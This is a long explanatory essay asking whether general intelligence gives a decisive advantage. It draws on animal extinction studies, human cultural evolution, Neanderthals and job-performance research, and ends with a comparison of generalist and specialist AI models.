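Studies of living species leave out those already extinct, which may include the ones that were easiest to wipe out. Suppose a region has 100 small-brained and 100 large-brained species, and hunters can easily reach 40 of each. The first wave of hunting wipes out 36 of the 40 small-brained species within reach but only 18 of the 40 large-brained ones, because those animals learn to hide. This leaves 64 small-brained species, 4 of them within easy reach, and 82 large-brained species, 22 of them within easy reach.

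In this invented case, a large brain halves the risk of extinction for any species that hunters can reach. But if hunting continues unchanged, it will wipe out about 4 of the 64 small-brained species (6%) and 10 of the 82 large-brained ones (12%). A biologist who arrived after the first wave would therefore conclude that a large brain doubles the risk.

The link between large brains and extinction risk was especially strong in the Americas. In 2016, Abelson suggested that "endangerment filtering" was responsible, because large-bodied species there had already suffered heavy losses, according to Business Recorder.

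Ten years later, Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues tested the effect of the time span directly in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (2026). For 64 tropical forest sites, they listed the mammals of at least 1 kg that would live there today if people had caused no extinctions in the past 130,000 years. The lists contained 210 species, 11 of which are extinct everywhere. Range maps showed which species survive in each region, usually a country, and automatic cameras recorded which ones still live at each site.

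In an analysis that kept all 210 species in every comparison, small-brained species did worse worldwide, within regions and at single sites. A second analysis removed species as they were lost, much as a biologist who studies only living animals would. It left the 11 extinct species out of the regional comparison, and left species missing from a region out of the comparison of sites there. Brain size then had no detectable effect in regions or at sites.

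Schowanek and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier studies. Those that included long-extinct species, such as the one by Dembitzer and colleagues, found that large brains protect against extinction, while those restricted to living species found the reverse. This is a good explanation of why the benefit disappears, but it doesn't fully explain the harm. In the tropical forests, the effect of brain size disappeared but didn't reverse. Filtering can produce a reversal, as the invented example shows, but slow breeding is a simpler explanation for the higher risk among large-brained living mammals.

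These two explanations fit together rather well. Schowanek and colleagues' model included generation length, the typical age of parents, as a separate trait. Over 130,000 years, small brains and long generations each raised the risk of extinction. So flexible behavior may have helped species survive throughout while slow breeding harmed them, and the balance between the two may have depended on the period.

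The evidence has some weaknesses. The 11 extinct species seem to account for most of the brain-size effect, and tropical forests preserve fossils poorly, so other extinct species may be missing from the list. Of the 64 sites, 56 lie wholly or partly in protected areas. That probably explains why large and slow-breeding mammals unexpectedly did better than others at single sites once the extinct species were excluded. Guards and fences can reduce the risk that a trait would create elsewhere.

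Over this time span, the dangers changed as well as the list of species. A mammal 50,000 years ago might have faced spears and a drying climate, and its descendants face guns, roads and plantations. Filtering would hide the value of a large brain, whereas new dangers could remove it, and either could happen without the other. Schowanek and colleagues can't separate the two effects, so it helps to look at the threats one by one.

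### Which threats does flexible behavior help against?

*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) tests whether brain mass predicts extinction risk in 314 mammal species. Species with larger brains tended to be at greater risk from nearly every important threat, including farming, building and hunting, and brain mass was the most consistent predictor of the traits studied. Its effect was strongest for climate change. These results seem to count against the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

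However, the models for single threats use a weak measure of danger. Asanbe counted a species as threatened by farming if farming appeared anywhere on its Red List profile, at any level of severity. A mild threat to a leopard therefore counted as much as one about to wipe out a rare monkey. Biologists also study leopards and monkeys more than most rodents, so leopard and monkey profiles may list more threats. Asanbe notes that risk is hard to attribute to slow-acting causes such as climate change, which appeared on only 36 species' profiles. The study is useful evidence that large-brained mammals are in trouble in Nigeria, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

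For birds, researchers can use reports of innovation instead of brain size. They matched more than 3,800 such reports with the Red List ratings of 8,641 species. Species with at least one reported innovation were at lower risk of extinction, and their populations were more likely to be stable or growing. Among the 1,248 species with reported innovations, those with more innovations were at even lower risk. Eating new foods and using new techniques seemed to help about equally.

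The researchers corrected for the number of scientific papers on each species and whether it lives in cities. The result held when they excluded little-studied birds and when they accounted for body size, generation length, and breadth of diet and habitat.

The result is more impressive because earlier extinctions should have made it harder to detect. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* reports that people's arrival on islands set off waves of bird extinction that peaked around 840 BCE and 1300 CE. At the later peak, birds were dying out about 80 times faster than normal. If inflexible species died out first, a study of living birds would underestimate the value of flexibility.

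Flexibility reduced the risk from habitat destruction, but the researchers found no such protection against invasive species or overexploitation, which includes hunting and trapping. Many birds face several threats at once, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of any single one. Instead, they compared how much innovation helped species that face a given threat with how much it helped species that don't.

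Abelson has been much less hopeful about habitat loss. ScienceAlert quotes Abelson as saying "There is no cognitive solution" for mammals in a forest that people are bulldozing. That is true of the animals living there at the time, but less true of their species. A crow that loses its forest may learn to feed in the fields that replace it, while a bird that eats only the fruit of one forest tree will starve there. If a parking lot or a poisoned stream replaces the forest, neither bird will be able to learn a way to survive there.

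Whether flexibility protects mammals in the same way is still an open question, according to *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*. The paper also points out that flexible animals come into conflict with people more easily, because an animal that learns to eat a new food may learn to eat crops.

### Outmatched or slow to breed?

The pattern in birds suggests that flexible behavior works against a problem such as a vanished food plant but fails against a more capable opponent. Unlike a felled forest, people adjust their methods when an animal learns to avoid them. If this interpretation is right, it would be some of the best evidence from animals for the contest claim.

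Invasive species are a poor fit for the idea that flexibility fails to protect birds because their opponent is more intelligent. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* identifies rats, cats and, on Guam, the brown tree snake as the worst invasive predators of birds since 1500. In Hawaii, pigs have altered the habitat in ways that help mosquitoes spread avian malaria. A snake isn't a better general problem-solver than a crow, and a malaria parasite has no brain. If flexibility fails against these threats too, the opponent's intelligence can't be the whole reason.

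A better explanation for many of these extinctions is that the species had lost their defenses. *Introduced Mammalian Predators Induce Behavioural Changes in Parental Care* describes how birds on islands without predators often became tame or flightless and laid few eggs. A flightless bird may understand that a cat is dangerous and still be unable to escape. Some island birds do adjust. The New Zealand species in that study changed how it cared for its young where predators had been introduced.

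The measure of flexibility may also be too narrow. The bird researchers counted only feeding innovations, such as eating a new kind of seed, so they would not have counted a bird that learned to stay out of shotgun range. They suggest this as one reason innovation seemed to help only against habitat loss.

Slow breeding is the strongest rival explanation. Suppose a crow population can grow by at most 5% a year and a grouse population by 50%. If hunters kill a share *h* of the animals each year, a population can hold steady only if

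growth multiplier × (1 − *h*) ≥ 1

The crows can therefore withstand losses of about 4.8% a year (1 − 1/1.05), and the grouse about 33% (1 − 1/1.5). Suppose the crows are clever enough to halve the rate at which hunters kill them, so that hunters take 20% of the grouse each year but only 10% of the crows. The grouse population can still grow by 20% a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), but the crow population shrinks by 5.5% a year (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945) and eventually disappears, even though each crow is better than each grouse at avoiding hunters.

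So a species can be hunted to extinction even if its intelligence works well against hunters. Telling the explanations apart requires comparing species that breed at similar rates. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues came close to doing this with 228 mammal species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. Long pregnancies and late weaning both predicted greater risk (p = 0.03 for each), as the slow-breeding explanation requires. With these held constant, species with larger brains were at somewhat lower risk, with a coefficient of −0.91 and a standard error of 0.57. That isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), but it weakly suggests that large brains are useful against people. The study had only 40 species threatened by habitat loss without hunting, far too few to draw any conclusion about them.

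Studies of individual animals avoid the problem of breeding rates because they only record which ones get killed. In *Brain size and the risk of getting shot* (2016), Anders Pape Møller and Johannes Erritzøe used a Danish taxidermy shop's records of nearly 4,000 birds, about 300 of which hunters had shot. The shot birds had brains 5% smaller on average, after corrections for species, age, sex and body size, but their livers and hearts were no different, according to Scientific American. Zink and Stuber disputed the finding in *No relationship between brain size and risk of being shot* (2017). They found, for instance, that relative brain size had no effect on a ring-necked pheasant's chance of getting shot.

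Cars are another new danger to birds. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* found that the share of birds killed by traffic fell from 60% at the smallest relative brain sizes to 0% at the largest. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and confirmed the basic result, but they found that the effect was subtle and that in some species the birds hit by cars had larger brains.

Larger brains may help animals escape natural predators mainly when the risk of attack is high. Researchers in Finland followed 486 small birds over two winters and compared the heads of birds that pygmy owls caught with the heads of the rest. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports that the owls' victims had skulls 2–7% smaller, and that head size was related to escape only when the risk of attack was high. Better-fed birds might have both larger heads and more strength to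 escape, so this doesn't prove that the survivors escaped because they were smarter.

The best case for the more-capable-opponent reading comes from whaling. When crews hunted sperm whales from open boats in the 18th and 19th centuries, their success with harpoons fell early on. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* attributes the fall to whales learning defensive tactics from one another. Flexible behavior therefore worked against human hunters for a while, but whalers could learn too. They later returned with engine-driven ships and explosive harpoons, which killed far more sperm whales than the open boats had, and the whales had no comparable way to improve their defenses.

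The side that could keep inventing won that contest, as the contest claim predicts. But a female sperm whale raises a single calf every few years, so the population would have collapsed under much less hunting than a faster-breeding animal could withstand. Even in this case, the hunters' capability and the whales' slow breeding both worked against the whales, and we can't tell from the history of whaling how they would have fared with only one of these disadvantages.

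## How humans came to dominate other species

The explosive harpoon came late in a long series of human inventions. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago lived in almost every habitat on land except Antarctica and some Pacific islands. No other land vertebrate has such a wide range. Many of the largest animals died out as people spread.

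The rise of humans is the best candidate for a case in which general intelligence gave a species a decisive advantage. But humans also have language, hands, teachers and many allies, and researchers disagree about which of these explain their dominance. Some credit individuals' ability to reason out new tactics on the spot, while others credit knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it. A clever newcomer should start winning soon after it arrives if the first group is right, but if the second is right, its intelligence is worth little until it learns what others already know.

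### Faster than evolution

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that needs it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armor and stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve sharper teeth or better livers, and each round of this arms race takes many generations. A person who understands cause and effect can overcome one of these defenses in an afternoon, by digging a pit or soaking the poison out of a root. If deer need a hundred generations of three years each to evolve a fear of pits, hunters have 300 years to devise another method.

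Sperm whales learned new defenses against whalers within their own lifetimes, though they couldn't keep up with the whalers. Pinker therefore exaggerates somewhat when he writes that other organisms can defend themselves only in evolutionary time.

Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. A cloud of insects shows which burrows are in use. The hunters burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance to make heavy smoke, then seal the other exits where the smoke comes out. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot and marked the spot above it. He pulled the vine out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow, and the next hole reached the armadillo. Some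 of this knowledge was inherited, probably including the termite fuel, and some was improvised, probably including the vine.

Pinker attributes human dominance over other species to practical know-how, cooperation with non-relatives and grammatical language, each of which makes the other two more valuable. Someone who teaches fishing keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Knowledge is therefore ideal to trade, because it is valuable to the receiver and the giver loses little by sharing it.

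The theory has to explain why a mind that evolved for hunting can also do algebra. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, found this so puzzling that he credited a higher intelligence. Pinker argues that people reuse their concepts of space and force to think about abstract subjects. We say that a meeting "went" from three to four o'clock, or that an inheritance "went" to Fred. The logic carries over too. A thing that has changed owners no longer belongs to the first owner, just as a thing that has moved is no longer in the first place. If Pinker is right, general intelligence can grow out of specialized abilities when people apply them to new subjects. He adds that this doesn't come easily, since untrained people tend to have medieval ideas about motion and need years of school to replace them.

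### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic.

Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out alone how to survive an Arctic winter, as the local Inuit routinely did. At around −30 °C, a person needs a fitted parka, preferably of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and a bone needle that makes holes narrower than the thread. They also need a snow house with a long, low entrance tunnel, which can keep the inside at 10 to 20 °C. Because there is no firewood, they need a stone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, they have to find a seal's breathing hole under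 the snow, hang a bit of down over it, and stand still in the dark, perhaps for hours, until the down moves.

Sir John Franklin's expedition had the best equipment of any British polar voyage when it became stuck in the ice off King William Island in 1846. Every man died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbor means "lots of fat." When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he had the Netsilik teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his whole crew survived both winters.

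The comparison isn't entirely fair to Franklin, because he had well over a hundred men to feed while Amundsen had six, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's crew. Still, the British were as intelligent as the Inuit nearby, and in about two years they didn't learn to live as the Inuit did.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 found a people without kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered the missing tools but didn't know how to make them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit took up the tools at once, and their shrinking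 population began to grow. Their brains presumably stayed the same throughout, so the difference was in their knowledge. Deaths from the epidemic could explain some of the population decline, but not why the group went without kayaks for forty years.

It's tempting to conclude that copying is simply a cheap way to get the benefits of intelligence. Boyd and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because of a result that goes back to the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Suppose that working out the best food for current conditions is worth 10 points to a forager but costs 4 in time and mistakes, which leaves 6. Copying costs nothing. But conditions change in one generation out of five, and whatever people learned before the change is then worthless. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who worked things out for themselves, so they are right 80% of the time and average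 8 points. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be badly out of date. When a share *q* of the population copies, a copier is right with probability

0.8 × (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.8*q*)

At *q* = 0.625 this equals 0.6, so copiers also average 6 points and copying stops spreading. Everyone is then as well off as before anyone copied.

Copying makes the whole population better off only if it also improves what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen. People can work things out when that is easy and copy when it's hard, they can copy whoever is most successful, and they can add small improvements to what they copied. The last is powerful because the improvements compound. In a hypothetical species of brilliant inventors, each person makes a bow 10% better in a lifetime, but their children start again from the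 original. In a second species, each generation improves the bow by only 1% but passes it on. After ten generations the second species has the better bow, and after a hundred its bow is 2.7 times as good as the original.

People can even improve a tool without understanding much about how it works. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters made clumsy copies of the plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates turned out to hold the kayak steady. This progress was accidental, as Boyd and colleagues say, but Reimer came up with his attempts through exactly the kind of reasoning that Pinker describes.

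The two theories differ most clearly on whether people understand their own tools and customs. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. These taboos protect them from toxins, but the women give quite different reasons for them and learn the rules mainly from women with high standing. Children also copy what they don't understand. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps, children repeat those steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but copying every step is safer in a society full of useful practices that nobody can explain.

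This evidence counts against the idea that a clever newcomer can do without what others know. General intelligence still matters, though, because a large part of it is the ability to learn almost anything from other people. Amundsen, for example, learned a way of life in two winters that no ape could learn.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should do better at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other minds. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

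| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Telling from a noise where food is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Pointing to get hidden food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Human brains are about three times the size of ape brains, yet children did no better than chimpanzees on tasks involving objects. On social tasks, they did twice as well. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have specialized social skills that emerge early and let children learn other skills from their culture.

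Much of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from copying, which the researchers tested with just three trials. The social score averages three scales. Without the copying scale, children would score about 69% and chimpanzees about 49%, a gap of 20 points instead of 38. That is still a real difference, and if Boyd and colleagues are right, copying is the skill that matters most.

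A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and mostly grown, while the children were not yet three. The tests show which human abilities develop first, but they can't rule out that adults have an advantage in physical reasoning apart from what they learn from others. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on the physical tasks that involved judging causes without handling a tool. The human specialty might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be a much more general ability than social skill.

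The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in intelligence. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* cites later work in which small-brained lemurs did as well as larger-brained primates on many physical and social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on the social tasks and worse on the physical ones. Dogs haven't built up any technology, so being good with people can't be enough to produce it.

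*The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that, contrary to the usual account, our ancestors may have come to depend on shared knowledge first, and that this dependence then favored better minds. The argument rests on the finding that most abilities once thought unique to humans, such as teaching, exist to some degree in other species. Boyd and colleagues likewise think that a growing stock of useful knowledge favored bigger brains to store it. Pinker thinks that know-how, cooperation and language drove each other. If intelligence and culture each helped the other grow, there may be no answer to how much of human success each one caused.

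### Neanderthals and the long wait

The extinction of the Neanderthals is hard to explain if large brains are what allowed humans to dominate other species. Neanderthals' brains were as big as ours and their hunting weapons were similar in design, according to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*. They also had the advantage of experience, having lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived. Yet they disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago.

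Nobody knows exactly why Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* lists four kinds of explanation: small numbers, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding. All four can be partly true. Only competition is a contest in the ordinary sense, and it needn't have involved fighting. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that researchers haven't confirmed direct confrontations, though two species that live in the same way in the same place can rarely coexist for long.

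Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals through larger numbers alone, without any difference in ability. Suppose that modern humans joining a Neanderthal population contributed 1% of its ancestry in each generation. After *n* generations the Neanderthal share would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 generations and to 1% after about 460, or around 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. A larger inflow would be faster, and a bigger neighboring population could sustain one with little effect on its own size. Neanderthals did have a much smaller breeding population than modern humans. But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* found no significant rise in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals, so inbreeding alone probably didn't cause their extinction.

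Modern humans may still have been more numerous *because* of some ability, such as making better tools or forming wider alliances, that let the same valley feed twice as many people. That ability would then explain why they won, even if their numbers were the immediate cause. Brains of equal size can also differ in how they work. The Neanderthal case therefore shows that a brain as large as ours wasn't enough to win, but not that intelligence was irrelevant.

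The history of our own species supports the same conclusion. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and some four-fifths of that time passed before the expansion that carried it around the world. In *From hominins to humans*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2011) examines this long lag between when people first looked modern and when they began to behave that way. Individual intelligence could still explain the expansion if the brain improved late. *Expanding the causal menu* recounts that archaeologists long believed a sudden revolution took place in Europe about 50,000 years ago. But the archaeologist Brian Stewart thinks that most major advances in cognition had probably already happened in the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals, according to the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*.

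Accumulating knowledge explains the wait more easily. If know-how had doubled every 30,000 years, it would have grown about a thousandfold in 300,000 years, with half of that gain in the last 30,000. Such growth looks like a long period of nothing followed by a revolution, even though the brain stays the same. The real path was surely less smooth, since small groups can lose knowledge, as the Polar Inuit did.

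### A generalist made of specialists

In *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens*, the archaeologist Patrick Roberts and Stewart (2018) reviewed the evidence for how our species spread between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago, and described humans as "generalist specialists". Ecologists usually class a species as one or the other, but humans fit both descriptions. Our species lived almost everywhere, while a particular population might specialize in living in mountain rainforest or hunting mammoths in the far north. In the Max Planck Society's *Homo sapiens' secret of success*, Stewart suggests that sharing food with non-relatives, trading over long distances and taking part in common rituals may have helped.

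A species can have a much broader niche than any of its populations, as Levins's measure of niche breadth shows. Suppose there are five equal populations, each of which gets 90% of its food from its own main habitat and 10% from one neighboring habitat, and that each habitat is the neighboring one for exactly one population. Each population has a breadth of only 1.2, like the seed-eating finch, but the species as a whole uses all five habitats equally and has a breadth of 5.

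A finch population can hedge its bets by including some birds with bills suited to seeds and others with bills suited to insects, but a finch can't change its bill. A child born to mammoth hunters and raised in a rainforest would have learned how to live in the rainforest. Much of the advantage of general intelligence in humans therefore came from producing specialists, and different ones when conditions changed. The training was slow. Data that Pinker cites show that men in foraging societies don't bring in as much food as they eat until about age 18, and that the amount they bring in peaks at 32.

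This makes the choice between general intelligence and specialized capability partly a false one. Franklin's men had the same general ability as the Netsilik, but they died without the highly specialized skill that Netsilik hunters used to catch seals at breathing holes.

### General ability at work

Far more data is available for another comparison, between modern workers. Workers in the same job all have language and a shared culture, so differences between them are better evidence of individual ability. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined decades of research and estimated a correlation of 0.51 between scores on tests of general mental ability and job performance, which made the tests one of the best predictors available.

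Much of the figure came from a statistical correction. Employers hire the applicants they think best, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and this shrinks the correlation. The usual correction is

corrected *r* = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

where *u* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. The result depends heavily on *u*. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, report that earlier analyses took employees' scores to be 65% as spread out as applicants', while their own data gave 89%. The first figure turns an observed correlation of 0.25 into 0.37, and the second turns it into only 0.28.

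Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job. These people hadn't been hired based on the test, so hiring had usually narrowed the range of their scores very little, but earlier researchers had still applied the large correction to them. Without it, the estimate falls to 0.31. The older data also came mostly from manufacturing. For studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability (2023)* estimates the figure at 0.22.

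Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, calls the revision premature because it leaves out corrections for the narrowed spread and ignores job complexity. Sackett and his co-authors reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor correcting whenever the necessary information exists. In 2025 Kulikowski and five colleagues published another defense of ability tests. The first objection partly holds for the 0.31 estimate, which is deliberately cautious. It holds less for the newer figure, because an earlier version of that analysis, covering 113 studies, corrected for the narrowed spread and still reached only 0.23. Ability may well matter more in complex jobs than these averages suggest.

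Even the highest estimate is far from decisive. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the better scorer of two random applicants turns out to be the better worker with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

which is 67% for a correlation of 0.51, 60% for 0.31 and 57% for 0.22. These are the odds of a slightly stronger chess player, not of one who can give away a queen.

Job-specific measures now predict performance better than tests of general ability. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, though it varies widely between studies. Tests of job knowledge and samples of actual work also predict performance well. But many of these measures only make sense for people who already know the work. Sackett and colleagues say that general ability is still the best available predictor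 when an employer must provide long and expensive training. This fits the novelty claim, since general ability better predicts who can learn a new job, while specialized knowledge better predicts who does a familiar one well.

Psychologists also disagree about whether specific mental abilities, such as processing speed or visual skill, help predict how people do at work once general intelligence (g) is known. The standard answer was "not much more than g." Nye and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly looked at abilities that overlap heavily with g. When they included other abilities, the share of variation explained rose by 16 percentage points for performance on core job tasks, 33 for training, and 9 for helping colleagues.

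These gains don't show that narrow abilities matter more than general ability. If narrow abilities were specialized, skill with numbers should help accountants more than people whose jobs involve few numbers, but matching the ability to the job made no detectable difference. The scores also overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects statistically. In the full regressions, the weight on general ability became negative, which would imply that being brighter makes people worse at their jobs. A method designed for overlapping measures brought the weight back to about zero.

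Like the g factor, these figures describe differences within one species, so the effect could be small among workers and still be enormous between people and gorillas.

### What one case can show

Pinker acknowledges that statistical tests across species cannot show why our ancestors, rather than other animals, entered the cognitive niche, because *Homo sapiens* is too unusual.

The people studying how humans came to dominate other species also belong to the dominant species. Suppose that one species evolves general intelligence on each of a thousand planets. Perhaps 900 of these species come to dominate their planets, or perhaps only ten do and the rest die out or remain scarce. In either case, most of those who write histories of how intelligence led to dominance belong to a species that became dominant. Finding ourselves among them therefore tells us very little about whether general intelligence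 usually leads to dominance or rarely does.

This selection effect is only partial, because a species can ask whether intelligence is decisive before it dominates anything. Someone who asked 100,000 years ago would have seen a thinly spread primate and had good reason to say no. But dominant species become numerous, so most of the people who have ever lived were born after the outcome was clear. Extinct human relatives provide some evidence, since they were intelligent but did not become dominant. Neanderthals had large brains, weapons and a long head start in Europe, yet they died out. They aren't an independent trial, though, because modern humans may have contributed to their extinction.

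This bias affects any estimate of how *often* intelligence leads to dominance, but it distorts the evidence about how humans became dominant much less. That evidence includes comparisons between people with similar brains and different knowledge, such as the Polar Inuit before and after they recovered the kayak, or Franklin's crew and Amundsen's on the same island. The results would be the same whichever species made the comparisons.

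## General and specialized AI systems on the same tasks

Humans are a single case of general intelligence that nobody can rerun, but AI systems come in many versions, so researchers can test broad and narrow ones on the same problems. Developers train a *generalist model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, for a wide range of tasks. They train or build a *specialist model*, such as a chess engine, for one task or field.

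The models in these comparisons rarely differ only in breadth, though. One is usually also newer, larger, or trained on more data, and any of these differences could explain why it performed better.

### The no free lunch theorem

People who favor specialists often cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, in which an algorithm tries one option after another and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Wolpert and Macready proved that all algorithms that never repeat an option do equally well on average, if the average covers every possible problem. In symbols, for any two such algorithms A and B,

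Σ P(results | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(results | *f*, *m*, B)

Here *f* is a function that gives each option a value, *m* is the number of options tried, and the sum is over all possible functions.

Suppose there are three rocks in a row, and each either has a grub under it or doesn't, which makes eight possible arrangements. A crow has time to turn over two rocks. One crow always turns over the first and second. Another turns over the first, then the second if it found a grub or the third if it didn't. Over the eight arrangements, each crow finds two grubs twice, one grub four times and nothing twice, for an average of one grub. No rule can beat that average when all eight arrangements are equally likely, because whether there is a grub under the first rock doesn't change the odds for the other two.

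If grubs live in clusters, the two alternating arrangements (grub, nothing, grub and nothing, grub, nothing) never occur. Over the other six, the crow that responds to what it finds gets seven grubs and the crow with the fixed order gets six. A third crow that does the reverse, leaving the area after a success and staying after a failure, gets five. The theorem still holds over all eight arrangements, but the responsive crow loses its lead only in the two that never occur.

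Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible functions, almost all of which are like random noise. If these functions were all equally likely, nobody could learn anything, and a specialist would gain no more from practice than a generalist. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions about its problems, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow. The assumption that nearby things tend to be alike helps with finding grubs, predicting the weather and interpreting photographs, so one learner can use it for all three.

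### Transfer between tasks

Whether training on many tasks helps or hurts an AI system depends on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Transfer is positive if performance improves and negative if it gets worse. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce its errors. When two tasks depend on the same patterns, training on them moves the weights in the same direction. Other pairs of tasks move the weights in opposite directions or compete for the network's limited capacity.

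A small amount of transfer can make a big difference. Suppose a hundred specialists each get one unit of training for their own task, and a unit spent on any task is worth *s* units on each of the others. A generalist that divides *k* units evenly then has the equivalent of

*k* × (1 + 99*s*) / 100

units on every task. Without transfer, it needs 100 units to match the specialists, exactly as much as they cost together. If *s* is 0.1, it needs only about 9. If *s* is −0.005, a very slight interference, it needs about 198.

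With *s* at 0.1, a specialist could still win if its developer spent ten units on its task. But the generalist's developer can recover its costs from customers for a hundred tasks, while the specialist's developer has customers for only one. The model is invented, and real transfer varies between pairs of tasks, but it shows why an argument that assumes equal budgets may not describe the market.

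Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which describes a very large model for science, discusses both an advantage and a drawback of using one model for many tasks. It cites earlier work on machine translation in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of a model for one pair. That is still smaller than hundreds of separate models combined. The laboratory also warns that mixing chemical formulas and protein sequences with ordinary text can cause negative transfer. To limit this, its researchers rewrote tables of data as sentences, varied the wording of the questions, and gave scientific and general material different opening instructions, which lets a single model behave a little like two.

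### The case for specialized AI

In February 2026, LeCun, who had argued with Hassabis over whether humans are general, set out his view with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that limited resources and competition tend to produce specialization. An organism that can live in several environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and companies that fall below the standard in their market disappear. By the same logic, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that only folds proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that greatly improved protein structure prediction in 2021 with a design and training specific to that task.

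They support this with a version of the no free lunch theorem. An approach that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few will do better. This separate argument about budgets works if the budgets are equal and effort on one task does nothing for the others, which is the case of *s* = 0 above. It matters less for real systems, because no developer tries to cover infinitely many tasks.

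Goldfeder and colleagues concede two points that narrow the disagreement. They accept what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods using more computing power tend to beat those based on human knowledge of a field. Developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, they say, but the model will still benefit from focusing on proteins. They also accept that a generalist could match the specialist if it developed specialized parts internally.

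Some generalists develop specialized parts. Many large language models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly several models use their experts on a given subject, with a score of 0 for perfectly even use. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 0.99 on medical questions and 0.94 on legal ones, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 on both, so Qwen relied much more heavily on particular experts for these subjects. Wang, Lu and colleagues caution that a high score isn't enough for good performance.

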